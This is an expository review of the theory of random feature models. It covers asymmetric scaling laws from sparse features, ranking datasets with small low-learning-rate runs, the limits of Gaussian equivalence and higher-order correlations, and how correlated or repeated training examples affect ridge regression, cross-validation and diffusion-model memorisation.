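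### Rare features make data worth less than width

The exponents for data and width are equal on hard tasks because the theory assumes Gaussian features, so every example contains a little of every feature. But much of what a language model has to learn appears in only some examples. For instance, the name of a rare disease appears in very few documents, and a model can't learn what it means from the others.

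*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) adds sparse features to the model. Feature j is nonzero with probability j^(−s), so a larger s makes the features rarer. Its size when nonzero is set so that its variance is j^(−b). The target gives all features weights of similar size, which makes a equal to b.

Among P examples, feature j appears about P·j^(−s) times. Most features beyond j = P^(1/s) therefore never appear, so the student cannot learn their weights. If s is greater than 1, this threshold is far below P. The loss from limited data is the variance of the unseen features, which falls as P^(−(b−1)/s). The loss from limited width still falls as N^(−(b−1)), as it does for Gaussian features.

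Sous and Winer's main example has s = 2 and b = 3.3. With 10,000 examples, only about 177 different features appear. The loss exponent is 2.3 for width but 1.15 for data. Gaussian features with the same covariance would give 2.3 for both, so a theory that uses only the data's covariance would overestimate how much extra examples help. The peak in the test loss also moves, from N = P to N close to the number of features seen, which here grows as the square root of P.

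This also changes the best use of compute. Sous and Winer assume that training to the end takes compute C equal to NP times the smaller of N and P. For features that are always active, N and P should then each grow as C^(1/3). In the sparse example, the number of examples should grow as C^(1/2) and the width only as C^(1/4).

Sous and Winer repeated the experiment with ReLU features, which their theory doesn't cover. The fitted exponent was about 1.2 for data and 1.5 for width with sparse inputs, and 1.5 for both with dense inputs. The asymmetry remained but was much smaller than in the linear model, mainly because the exponent for width was lower. All of these results are for noiseless targets and training to completion. Sous and Winer expect that training for only one or a few epochs could partly or completely hide the effect.

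### Using small runs to choose data for large ones

Developers who want to compare several ways of filtering or mixing training data would need too much compute to train a full-sized model on each, so they usually train a small model on each dataset and pick the one with the lowest loss. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the choice can depend on training details that shouldn't affect it. They trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. DCLM gave the lower loss at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates gave the lower loss at a slightly higher rate.

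One proposal for ranking datasets with small models is to train them with a tiny learning rate, 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A random feature model helps explain why this should work. In that model, it can be proved that if the width is above some threshold and the learning rate is low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would for an infinitely wide model. The change in validation loss during SGD has a steady part, which reflects how good the data is, and a random part from the noisy steps. A low learning rate shrinks the random part until the steady part determines the ranking.

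The width threshold is a real restriction. Suppose the loss is 0.10 + N^(−0.5) on one dataset and 0.11 + 0.5N^(−0.5) on another. The first dataset gives lower loss at widths above 2,500, but the second gives lower loss at every width below that, and no choice of learning rate would change this.

The method worked well on the models that Wang and colleagues tested. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the larger models, which had up to a billion parameters, separately for each dataset. With low learning rates, all three families of small models produced rankings that had a correlation above 0.92 with those from a larger GPT-2 model, compared with less than 0.75 at standard learning rates. Choosing data with the standard method could also raise validation loss by more than 0.25 when the developer followed up only the few top-ranked datasets. The tests covered training for a single epoch, so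 they don't show whether the method works when models train on the same data more than once.

The proof uses an infinitely wide random feature model in place of a large, well-tuned network, which is a strong assumption. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the method works.

Each of these scaling laws also assumes that the training recipe stays fixed as N, P and t grow. The exponents a and b depend on the data and the features, and the best split of compute also depends on the optimiser. Paquette and colleagues note that a different algorithm could change the result where SGD noise is the limiting factor, and the learning-rate schedules of Bordelon and Mori do improve the exponent. If a developer switches to better data or a better optimiser, a law fitted to earlier runs will predict too high a loss for the new run.

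## Which correlations can fixed random weights use, and which need trained weights?

Most of the theory so far describes random features by their mean and covariance and assumes the rest of their distribution doesn't matter. This assumption often gives the right answer, but it fails for the rare features of Sous and Winer, which have the same covariance as Gaussian features but need more data. The cases where it fails help separate what a random feature model can learn from what only a trained network can.

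### What Gaussian equivalence states

In some settings, replacing a large random feature model's features and the signal behind the label with Gaussian variables changes neither the training error nor the test error. This result is called Gaussian equivalence. For every example, the N Gaussian variables that replace the N features have the same mean and covariance as those features, and the Gaussian variable that replaces the signal keeps the signal's correlation with each feature.

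When the inputs are isotropic and Gaussian and N, P and d grow in proportion, the replacement has a simple form. If the weights uᵢ have length 1, feature i becomes

μ₀ + μ₁ uᵢ·x + μ* zᵢ

Here μ₀ is the average of σ(g) for a standard Gaussian variable g, μ₁ is the average of gσ(g), μ* is the standard deviation of the part of σ that is neither constant nor linear, and zᵢ is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. For ReLU, μ₀ is 0.40, and μ₁ and μ* are 0.50 and 0.30, as in the isotropic case above. The model therefore behaves like a linear model with noisy features.

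Noise can stand in for the nonlinear parts of the features because these parts are almost uncorrelated with each other. The covariance between the quadratic parts of features i and j is proportional to (uᵢ·uⱼ)². For random directions this averages 1/d and varies by about √2/d from pair to pair. The average is the same for every pair, so it only adds one strong mode that acts like a constant. The variation could matter more. Its squares, summed over all the other features, total about 2N/d² when each feature's covariance with itself is scaled to 1. This sum is 0.002 when N = d = 1,000, so the quadratic parts are nearly uncorrelated, but it rises to 2 when N = d², where the correlations are no longer negligible.

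The nonlinear parts aren't Gaussian either, but a prediction is a weighted sum of N features, and a sum of many weakly dependent variables is close to Gaussian even when the variables are not. The error on a new input depends only on the prediction and the signal behind the label. If those two are jointly Gaussian, their means, variances and covariance determine the test error for any loss function.

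Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a central limit theorem of this kind and bounded the distance from a Gaussian. For random weights, one term in their bound is about 3N^(3/2)/d², up to a constant factor. When N = d, this term is 3/√d, which goes to zero as d grows. When N = d², it is 3d, so the bound is too large to be useful. The theorem also requires that the readout weights don't line up with the few strongest directions the features share.

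Training makes the readout weights depend on the examples, so a central limit theorem for fixed weights isn't enough. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hu and Lu handled this dependence for random features by replacing real examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time. If each of the P replacements changes the average training error by much less than 1/P, the total change is negligible.

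### The hidden manifold model

Part of this theory grew out of an attempt to find more realistic data. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) trained two-layer networks with a few hidden units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They also trained networks on independent Gaussian inputs labelled by a random "teacher" network. Two effects appeared with the digits but not with the Gaussian inputs.

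Networks with different random starting weights learned different functions while reaching the same test error. They disagreed about digit images roughly as often as they misclassified them, and on random Gaussian inputs they disagreed more as the networks got larger. By contrast, two networks trained on the teacher's labels computed the same function everywhere, as long as they had at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

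Test error on the digits fell without plateaus. On the Gaussian inputs, it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly when the hidden units began to specialise in different units of the teacher.

Goldt and colleagues then reproduced both effects with artificial data from what they called the hidden manifold model. Each example starts as D random numbers, its latent variables. The model uses a fixed table to mix them into 784 numbers, the number of pixels in a digit image, and applies a nonlinear function to each. The label depends on the latent variables and not directly on the 784 numbers. The experiments mostly used D = 10, and other researchers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of the digits at about 14.

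Both the inputs and the labelling rule mattered. When a teacher computed the labels from the 784 visible numbers instead, the networks agreed everywhere and the plateaus came back. The plateaus also came back when Goldt and colleagues used a network already trained on digits to label Gaussian noise, so a realistic labelling rule wasn't enough without realistic inputs.

A later version of the paper qualified the finding about plateaus. It compared networks of different sizes on images of digits, and all of them first reached roughly the error of a network with a single hidden unit before the larger ones improved further. The plateau therefore also occurs on real images, but it is hard to see in a single network's curve.

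The hidden manifold model is a random feature model if we treat its latent variables as the input and its visible numbers as the features. Goldt and colleagues proved their Gaussian equivalence theorem for this setting. It implies that the folding function f affects learning only through the averages of f(g), gf(g) and f(g)² for a standard Gaussian g. The published version, *Modeling the Influence of Data Structure on Learning in Neural Networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020), uses the result to track a two-layer network's test error throughout training.

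If the folding function is the sign function, every visible number is +1 or −1, which is far from Gaussian, and the inputs have many higher-order correlations. Yet in the limit of large sizes, the error depends only on the pairwise averages between visible numbers and between visible numbers and latent variables. A dataset can therefore have many higher-order correlations that a small network doesn't use.

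Goldt and colleagues tested how far this extends using inputs from deep image generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their theory used only the covariances of the generated data and matched simulations of both two-layer networks and models with fixed features. The equivalence is still a conjecture for deep generators. It assumes weakly correlated features and a teacher with independent random weights, so the labels in these tests lacked the special connection to the images' strong directions that real labels often have.

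### Strong directions that line up with the label

*Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition* (Demir and Doğan, 2024) studies what happens when such a connection exists. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is 1 + θ. The label is a nonlinear function of the input's position along a label direction. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between the spike and the label direction, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. N, P and d grow in proportion, which on isotropic inputs would make the random feature model equivalent to a noisy linear one.

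Whether it stays linear depends on how well the features correlate with the label. Let τᵢ be the correlation between uᵢ·x, the number that enters feature i, and the input's position along the label direction. Both σ and the labelling function split into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the average product of feature i and the label is a sum over degrees j of

(size of σ's part) × (size of the label's part) × τᵢʲ

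The degree-j part of feature i therefore helps only in proportion to τᵢʲ, and τᵢ is small. With N = d = 400 and isotropic inputs, τᵢ is typically 1/√400, or 0.05. The combined strength of the features is the sum of their squared contributions. Ignoring constant factors, this is 400 × 0.05² = 1 for the linear parts and 400 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0025 for the quadratic parts, so only the linear parts are useful.

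If the inputs now have a spike of strength θ = 20 exactly along the label direction, the spike accounts for most of the variation in the label's input and a larger share of the variation in every uᵢ·x. The typical τᵢ rises to 0.22, and the quadratic strength rises to 400 × 0.22⁴, or about 1. The hidden weights are still random, but the spike amplifies the label direction, so they pick it up well enough for their nonlinearity to be useful.

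Demir and Doğan proved that the random feature model is equivalent to a noisy polynomial model whose degree depends on the largest τᵢ. If the largest τᵢ is at most of order 1/√d, the model is effectively linear. If the spike is in an unrelated direction, the model stays effectively linear for every spike strength that the proof covers, because two random directions have an alignment of about 1/√d.

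The theorem guarantees linear behaviour below this boundary but doesn't establish that behaviour becomes nonlinear above it. Repeating the calculation for large d suggests that the quadratic parts survive only if θ grows at least as fast as √d, and the proof covers only slower growth. Simulations with d = 400 are consistent with this. With perfect alignment, the best linear activation did as well as the best cubic polynomial until θ passed about 11. With θ = 20, the two performed the same for alignments up to 0.3, the cubic gradually became better between 0.3 and 0.6, and it was clearly better above 0.6. ReLU features continued to match the polynomial theory in simulations with spikes stronger than the proof allows.

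Besides alignment, the activation and the label must share a nonlinear part of the same degree. ReLU has a quadratic part but no cubic one, while the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has a cubic part but no quadratic one. When the label was a ReLU function of the spike direction, ReLU features beat the linear model but tanh features didn't. The reverse was true when the label was a tanh function. Nonlinear features can also do worse than linear ones. For intermediate numbers of examples, ReLU features overfitted and had a higher test error than the best linear activation.

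Demir and Doğan checked the prediction on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, using 3,072 random features. They varied the correlation between images and labels by moving gradually from random labels to the true ones. The gap between the random feature model and its linear equivalent widened as the correlation grew. It still did so after they added enough Gaussian noise to the images for the two models to match at weak correlation. They tested only one pair of classes, but the results support their explanation for why random features often beat linear methods on real data, even though they can't in the theory for isotropic inputs.

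### When trained networks beat fixed features

An aligned spike, where the inputs vary most along the directions that matter for the label, partly substitutes for training the hidden weights, so a fixed-feature model can perform adequately. If the inputs instead vary about equally in all directions, the limit on polynomial degree applies in full, and a network that can turn its hidden weights towards the relevant directions has a large advantage. Demir and Doğan cite a 2020 paper by Ghorbani and co-authors for experiments in which fully trained networks outperform both random features and linearised networks.

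*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) measured this advantage for a spike of fixed strength. One class of inputs was isotropic Gaussian noise. The other was the same except along one hidden direction, where the variance was 6 instead of 1. The means were equal, so no linear function could separate the classes. A classifier had to find the hidden direction and check whether each input was unusually far from zero along it.

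Székely and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks and random feature models, both with 5d hidden units. With a number of examples proportional to d, the networks learned the task, and some of their hidden units turned towards the hidden direction. The random feature models performed closer to chance as d increased. With about d² examples, they learned something, but less than the networks.

Random features needed far more data than networks to use this correlation, even though it is pairwise and visible in the covariance. The spike has a fixed strength, so in high dimensions it barely changes what any random feature responds to. In Demir and Doğan's result, the spike gets stronger as d grows.

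### Correlations that the covariance can't show

Székely and colleagues then removed the difference in covariance altogether. They built their second task as follows.

1. Draw an isotropic Gaussian input. Inputs in the first class are left at this.
2. For the second class, pick one hidden direction and use it for every input. Flip a fair coin for each input and move it by +√θ or −√θ along that direction. They used θ = 10, so the inputs fall into two clusters about 6.3 apart, each with a spread of 1.
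3. Shrink the second class along the hidden direction until its variance there is 1 again. This step is called whitening.

Both classes now have mean zero and the same covariance. They differ only in the shape of their distribution along one direction, where the first class has a single Gaussian hump and the second has two humps, at about +0.95 and −0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. The average fourth power along that direction is 3 for the first class and about 1.35 for the second. The difference between these numbers is a fourth cumulant, which is why Székely and colleagues call this the spiked cumulant model.

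Given the hidden direction, the best possible rule classifies about 71% of inputs correctly. The hard part is finding that direction among all the others.

Székely and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited computing power, a number of examples proportional to d is about enough to find the hidden direction. They confirmed this in small dimensions, for directions whose entries are equal in size and differ only in sign, by trying all 2ᵈ possibilities. Algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of d seem to need about d² examples, though this conclusion depends on a conjecture that has held up on many benchmark problems but has not been proved in general. Whitening makes the task harder, since without it a quadratic function could find the direction from about d examples.

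Trained networks learned the task with about d² examples, the fewest an efficient algorithm could use if the conjecture is true. Random features did no better than chance with either d or d² examples.

The random feature models had only 5d features, which complicates the comparison. For large d, that width alone should limit a random feature model to linear functions of isotropic inputs, however many examples it has. The limit wasn't strict at the sizes tested, though, because the same kind of model had partly learned the variance task. A wider model with about d² features and examples could fit quadratic functions, but it should also fail here because the two classes first differ at degree four. By the same rule, a random feature model would need on the order of d⁴ features and d⁴ examples to separate them, or 100 million of each when d = 100. A trained network needs on the order of 10,000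 examples at that dimension.

A theory that replaces each class with a Gaussian of the same covariance would predict chance accuracy, because the two Gaussians are identical. That prediction is correct for the random feature model at these sizes but wrong for the trained network. Gaussian equivalence can therefore be accurate for a random feature model but misleading about the networks that model is meant to represent.

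### Higher-order correlations in images

Hiding information in a single direction is artificial, so Székely and colleagues tried a task closer to images. They drew rows of correlated Gaussian "pixels" and passed each pixel through a function that flattens large values, which creates sharp edges. The task was to distinguish these inputs from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Many directions in these inputs carry some of the signal.

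This time they used the scaling trick of Chizat and colleagues to move a network gradually from full training to the lazy regime. The lazier the network, the more examples it needed. With 20 pixels, the laziest network didn't learn the task even from 20,000 training examples, although it had the same architecture as the networks that succeeded.

Refinetti and colleagues made copies of CIFAR-10, a set of real photographs, without higher-order correlations. According to Székely and colleagues, removing these correlations from each class of the training set cut the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. Part of that drop may have come from the mismatch between altered training images and ordinary test images, but a drop that large is hard to explain unless the networks normally get much of their accuracy from correlations that the covariance misses.

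This is consistent with the success of Bordelon and Pehlevan's Gaussian theory on the same photographs, because the covariance they measured was that of the features, not the pixels. The average product of σ(u·x) and σ(v·x) depends on the whole distribution of x, including its higher-order correlations, so the feature covariance already reflected them.

A random feature model can detect higher-order correlations, but with difficulty. Its features point in useful directions only by chance, so the correlations are spread thinly over a huge number of weak modes.

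### Gaussian equivalence can fail on isotropic inputs

In all the cases so far, the failure came from structure in the inputs. Wen and colleagues found a failure that occurs without such structure. Their inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, the easiest case for the theory, but N and P grow in proportion to d² instead of d.

At that size the quadratic parts of the features are no longer noise, and the model learns quadratic functions of the input. Apart from a constant, every such function has the form

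b₁(g₁² − 1) + b₂(g₂² − 1) + … + b_d(g_d² − 1)

where the g's are the input's coordinates along some set of perpendicular axes and the b's are fixed numbers. If the target is a random quadratic polynomial, all the b's are small. The sum then has many comparable terms and is close to Gaussian. But if the target depends on a single direction, as the output of a single hidden unit does, one b is large and the rest are zero. What the model learns then contains a term proportional to g² − 1, which is strongly skewed, and adding more dimensions never averages it away.

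The fourth moment, or average fourth power, helps show how far these variables are from Gaussian. At variance 1, it is 3 for a Gaussian, 3.24 for a sum of 50 equal terms, and 15 for a single term. Wen and colleagues use a theorem for polynomials of this kind: if the variance is 1 and the fourth moment approaches 3, the whole distribution approaches a Gaussian.

In the proportional regime, this problem doesn't arise for isotropic Gaussian inputs, because the model learns only the linear part of the target. A linear function of a Gaussian input is also Gaussian, whether it depends on one direction or all of them.

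Wen and colleagues tested Gaussian equivalence by training ReLU random features in 50 dimensions on 1,250 examples. One target was a polynomial of a single direction, and the other was a random polynomial with the same amount of power at each degree. Gaussian equivalence predicts the same error for both. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, which support vector machines use to penalise predictions on the wrong side of a margin, and tested with either the squared error or the share of misclassified examples. The Gaussian prediction was right in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction target it was right only when they used the squared loss in training and the squared error in testing.

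Average squared error depends only on means, variances and covariances, which the Gaussian replacement preserves. The misclassification rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, a model that assigns a class by the sign of its prediction would label an input positive 32% of the time if the prediction were proportional to g² − 1, but 50% of the time if it were Gaussian with the same mean and variance. A non-quadratic training loss causes a similar problem during training, because the readout weights it selects also depend on the shape.

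This failure affects classifiers, which people usually train with a logistic loss and judge by accuracy. It doesn't affect most of the exact results in the earlier sections, because they use squared loss for both training and testing.

### The repair

The fix is to make everything Gaussian except the part that isn't. Suppose the target depends on the input only through its coordinate g along one direction. Wen and colleagues keep g as it is and replace feature i with

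μ₀ + μ₁rᵢg + μ₂rᵢ²(g² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian remainder

where rᵢ is the overlap between the weights uᵢ and the target's direction, and μ₂ is the size of σ's quadratic part. The remainder is independent of g and stands for everything else in the feature. They call this the conditional Gaussian equivalent model, because the features are Gaussian once one knows the value of g.

If the target depends on s directions, the repaired model has s(s+1)/2 extra non-Gaussian terms, regardless of the number of features. That is one term for a single direction and six for three. The model's training and test errors can therefore still be computed from a small, fixed set of equations.

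Wen and colleagues proved that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors when N and P grow as d². The proof assumes, among other conditions, a polynomial activation with a weak linear part, a smooth convex loss and a penalty on large weights. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but simulations with ReLU features in 50 dimensions also matched the repaired theory. If N and P grow as a higher power of d, the non-Gaussian part must include terms of higher degree, a case Wen and colleagues leave to a follow-up paper.

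Besides the test error, the correction changes the predicted width at which a random feature model can first classify all its training examples correctly. When the labels are pure noise, this threshold is one feature for every two examples. When the labels depend on a single direction, the threshold is different, and the uncorrected theory predicts it incorrectly. The corrected theory matched the threshold in simulations over a range of label-noise levels and widths.

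### Is the data at fault, or the target?

One can distinguish these failures by changing one ingredient at a time. Wen and colleagues changed only the target, replacing a random polynomial with a function of one direction while keeping the inputs isotropic, and this broke the equivalence. Measuring the inputs could not have predicted the failure, because they were the same in both cases.

Other failures come from the data, as with the rare features of Sous and Winer or datasets made up of several clusters. Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters at +1 and −1 along some direction. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, as for a standard Gaussian, but a prediction that follows this direction takes two values and almost never lands near zero. According to Wen and colleagues, Pesce and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single Gaussian with matching covariance gives the wrong test error for clustered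 data when the labelling rule correlates with the positions of the clusters or when the clusters have different spreads.

In Demir and Doğan's setting, the linear theory fails only when a strong input direction coincides with the label's direction. It holds when the strong direction is unrelated to the label. It also holds when the inputs are isotropic and the label depends on a single direction, as long as N and P are proportional to d.

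Székely and colleagues saw something similar in their variance task. The Gaussian prediction for random features matched their simulations with about d examples but failed with about d². They suggest that the spike creates a dominant direction in the features' covariance, and that this direction also solves the task.

The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. If the target causes it, the conditional model can fix it, provided that one knows which few directions the target depends on. If the data cause it, one needs a better description of the inputs, such as a separate Gaussian for each cluster. Even that description can give the wrong error. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mai and Liao of a model in which squared loss produces essentially the same classifier whether it trains on the real clusters or on Gaussian ones, but the classifier's error on the real data differs from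 its error on the Gaussian copy.

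## What is lost when training examples are treated as independent?

Nearly every exact solution so far assumes that the training examples are independent, but much real data isn't. In a time series such as daily temperatures, each value is usually close to the last. Web text contains many near-copies of the same page. A language model learns to predict each word of a document from the words before it, so two successive examples have nearly the same input. Sometimes the training method creates the dependence, as when an image generator learns from many noisy copies of each photograph.

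### The average no longer splits into a product

The earlier solutions replaced an average over P examples with a one-example average raised to the power P. In *Kernel Regression in Structured Non-IID Settings*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard proofs in learning theory also rely on this step, and that it fails when examples are dependent.

To see the failure, take one Gaussian feature ψ of variance λ and two examples, and average exp[a(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)/2]. If the examples are independent, the answer is 1/(1 − aλ), which is 2 at aλ = 0.5. Now suppose the two values have a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances 1.9λ and 0.1λ. The average is therefore

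1/√[(1 − 1.9aλ)(1 − 0.1aλ)]

which is 4.6 at aλ = 0.5.

The answer is again a product, but over combinations of examples instead of single examples. The correlations among P examples form a P-by-P table R, and the combinations are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues r₁, r₂ and so on. With many features, this works only if every feature has the same table R. A video whose background changes slowly and whose foreground changes quickly does not meet this condition.

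### How many independent examples is a correlated series worth?

Suppose a series has 10,000 points, neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation between points further apart is 0.81, 0.73 and so on. To estimate the average of the series, one averages the points. For independent points, the variance of this estimate is the variance of one point divided by 10,000. Here each point also overlaps with those on either side, which multiplies the variance by

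1 + 2(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …) = 19

The estimate is therefore as accurate as one from 10,000/19, or about 526, independent points. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

Regression has a different effective sample size. If a model fits one feature x to noisy labels, the error in its weight comes from the average of the products xₜεₜ, where εₜ is the label noise at point t. The correlation between two products is the correlation of the inputs times the correlation of the noise. If the noise is correlated in the same way as the inputs, neighbouring products have a correlation of 0.81, the sum above is 9.5 instead of 19, and the series is equivalent to about 1,050 independent points. If the noise is independent from point to point, the products are uncorrelated and all 10,000 points are effectively independent.

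Blocking, the traditional way to handle dependent data, ignores these differences. It cuts the series into consecutive blocks long enough to be nearly independent, and proofs then treat each block as one example. With blocks of 50 points, after which the correlation has dropped to 0.005, the 10,000 points count as only 200. According to *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024), this count is right only in the worst case, where all the points in a block are identical. The paper proves that for squared loss and a wide range of models, the main term in the error depends on the variance of sums of noise times prediction, as in the calculation above. How slowly dependence on the past fades then affects only an extra term, which shrinks faster as data accumulates.

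### Ridge regression on a correlated series

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, calculated the exact test error of a linear model with N Gaussian features and P correlated examples, when N and P are large. One covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λₖ, describes the correlations between features. Another, R, with eigenvalues rⱼ that average 1, describes the correlations between examples. The covariance between feature i in one example and feature j in another is the product of the corresponding entries of the two matrices. The test example is independent of the training set.

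As in the theory of scaling laws, limited data has the effect of raising the penalty on large weights from ρ to some κ. The model then learns a fraction gₖ = λₖ/(λₖ + κ) of the weight along mode k. With correlated examples, a second quantity κ′ does the same job for R. It gives the fraction fⱼ = rⱼ/(rⱼ + κ′) of the j-th pattern across the training examples that the model fits. Two conditions determine κ and κ′:

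Σ gₖ = Σ fⱼ = n, and κκ′ = ρP/n

If the label noise has variance σ² and the same correlations R as the inputs, the test error, including the noise in the fresh label, is

[Σ λₖw*ₖ²(1 − gₖ)² + σ²]/(1 − γ), where γ = (Σ gₖ²/Σ gₖ)(Σ fⱼ²/Σ fⱼ)

For independent examples, every fⱼ is n/P and the formula reduces to the known one.

The formula simplifies when the penalty approaches zero. The table below gives the extra test error from label noise of variance 1, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and a neighbour correlation of 0.9.

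| Features divided by examples (N/P) | Independent examples | Correlated inputs and noise | Correlated inputs, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 81 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

With 100 examples per feature, the one-feature calculation is about right. Correlated noise raises the error roughly ninefold, and independent noise does almost no harm. With many features, independent noise does more harm than correlated noise.

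When there are more features than examples, the model fits every training label exactly. If the inputs and noise have the same correlations, taking linear combinations of the examples can remove the correlations from both at once. An exact fit to the combined examples is also an exact fit to the originals, so the solution is the same as for independent data. Independent noise causes larger errors because the difference between two neighbouring inputs has a tenth of the variance it would have if they were independent, while the difference between their noise has the full variance. To fit both labels, the model needs large weights, which cause large errors on other inputs.

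Someone who knows the correlations can sometimes recover what a plain fit loses. In this series, subtracting 0.9 times the previous point from each input and label leaves independent examples with the same correct weights, so the fit gives the results in the second column of the table instead of the third. In general, the best fit uses the inverse of the noise correlations to weight the examples, but Atanasov and colleagues note that this inverse is difficult to estimate from data.

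Correlated examples also change the peak at N = P. With a fixed small penalty, they raise κ as if the penalty were larger, by a factor of up to 9.5 near the peak when the neighbour correlation is 0.9. The peak is therefore lower if the noise is correlated in the same way, but it is much higher if the noise is independent.

Correlations between training examples don't change the scaling exponent. For power-law eigenvalues and noiseless labels, the test error still falls as P^(−min(a−1, 2b)), where a and b are the task and spectral exponents. Atanasov and colleagues proved this for correlations that fall exponentially, that fall as a power law, or that exist only between nearest neighbours. In each case, the smallest eigenvalue of R stays above a fixed positive value however long the series is. At a neighbour correlation of 0.9, that value is 0.053. The exponent also held in simulations, even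 with a neighbour correlation of 0.99. The proof doesn't cover exact duplicates, which give R an eigenvalue of zero.

### Why cross-validation goes wrong

To choose a penalty, practitioners have to estimate the test error from their data. Cross-validation trains on some of the examples and tests on the rest. Generalised cross-validation needs only one fit. It multiplies the training error by 1/(1 − n/P)², where P is the number of training examples and n is the effective number of weights the model has fitted, which one can compute from the data. For independent examples, this estimate becomes exact as the model and the dataset grow.

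Scaling up the training error to estimate the test error can give badly wrong results when examples are correlated. Suppose there are 100 features, 200 examples and no penalty, with noise of variance 1. For independent examples, the training error is 0.5, and multiplying it by 4 gives the true test error, 2. If the inputs and noise each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring examples, the training error drops to 0.078, because both vary mostly through slow drifts and the model can fit much of the noise. Multiplying by 4 now gives 0.31, which is below the noise variance, the lowest test error any model could achieve. The true test error is 2.6.

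Naomi Altman had proposed a correction for correlated noise, but it gives 12.8 here, because it doesn't allow for correlated inputs. Atanasov and colleagues derived the right factor, which is

(κ/ρ) Σ fⱼ / Σ fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)

In this example it is about 34. The resulting estimate, called CorrGCV, requires the correlations between examples but not the true weights or the noise level. For a series whose statistics don't change over time, the correlation depends only on the gap between two points, so P numbers describe the whole table of correlations among P points.

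In simulated series with almost no correlation, all the estimates of test error agreed. When the correlation between neighbours was 0.99, only CorrGCV matched the measured test error, and only CorrGCV identified the best penalty. CorrGCV requires the noise to have the same correlations as the inputs. Otherwise the training error is no longer proportional to the test error, and no correction of this kind can work without knowing the noise level.

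Testing a model on held-out examples that are close in time to the training data underestimates its error further in the future. Suppose a model fits its training series exactly and is tested on the next point, which is 0.9 times the last training point plus a new part with variance 0.19. The model makes no error on the old part, so the measured error is only 19% of the error far in the future. Five steps ahead, it is 65%. Atanasov and colleagues found that this simple reduction closely matched their simulations of a strongly correlated series. By their formula, the reduction is smaller for a model with few features, which can't memorise the noise in the last few points.

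### Several noisy copies of one signal

Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of dependence. Their training set starts from P independent signals, and each signal appears m times with different random noise added. Examples from different signals are independent, but the m copies of one signal are not. They bounded the error of kernel ridge regression, which is what a very wide random feature model with a penalty amounts to. The part of the bound that comes from the randomness of the sample is proportional to

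r/P + (1 − r)/(mP)

where r, between 0 and 1, measures how similar two copies of the same signal are. If the copies are identical, r is 1 and the copies add nothing. If noise swamps the signal, r is near 0 and every copy counts as a new example.

By this formula, 1,000 signals with 10 copies each are worth about 5,300 independent examples if r = 0.1, about 1,800 if r = 0.5, and about 1,100 if r = 0.9. The 10,000 dependent examples are worth less than 10,000 independent ones, but at least as much as the 1,000 signals alone. Older bounds for dependent data get worse as m grows, even though extra copies do no harm. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by repeatedly cutting the data into three pieces and setting the middle one aside, so that the outer two are independent. They then treated the leftover pieces in the same way.

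They recommend training image generators with one noisy copy of each image when the added noise is weak, and up to about (1 − α)/α copies when it is strong, where α is the signal's share of the variance. For example, that is nine copies when the signal makes up a tenth of the variance. They tested this on a small network that learned to denoise points from two clusters, using batches of 128 noisy examples. One copy per point worked best at low noise, while several copies did better at high noise.

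The bound doesn't explain that last result. If the total number of noisy examples is fixed, the formula is always lowest with one copy per signal. Following the advice should at most roughly double the bound, but the formula gives no reason to expect an improvement. Zhang and colleagues also assume a penalty large enough to keep the kernel from fitting every signal individually. Without that penalty, extra copies can do real harm.

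### Random features with dependent examples

The clearest example of that harm comes from an exact solution of a random feature model. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, replaced the network with a random feature model and the images with Gaussian data. They calculated the training and test errors when N, P and d grow in proportion, with either one noisy copy of each data point or infinitely many.

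With one copy, the examples are independent and the test error has the usual peak at N = P. With infinitely many copies, the error is low when N is far below P, rises steeply near N = P and stays high for wider models. At low noise levels, the error is at least 100 times higher than with a single copy.

The model overfits because all the copies come from only P data points. It could not overfit if it had infinitely many independent examples. The function that best fits the copies moves every noisy input back towards the nearest training point, and a model wide enough to approximate this function reproduces its training data instead of generating anything new. Extra copies help when N is below P, because the model is too small to memorise and the copies average out the noise, but they cause memorisation when N is above P.

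George and colleagues simulated cases in between. With 50 copies per point, memorisation was common when there were more features than data points and absent when there were fewer. More copies also led to more memorisation in overparameterised U-Nets (a standard image network) trained on pictures of clothing.

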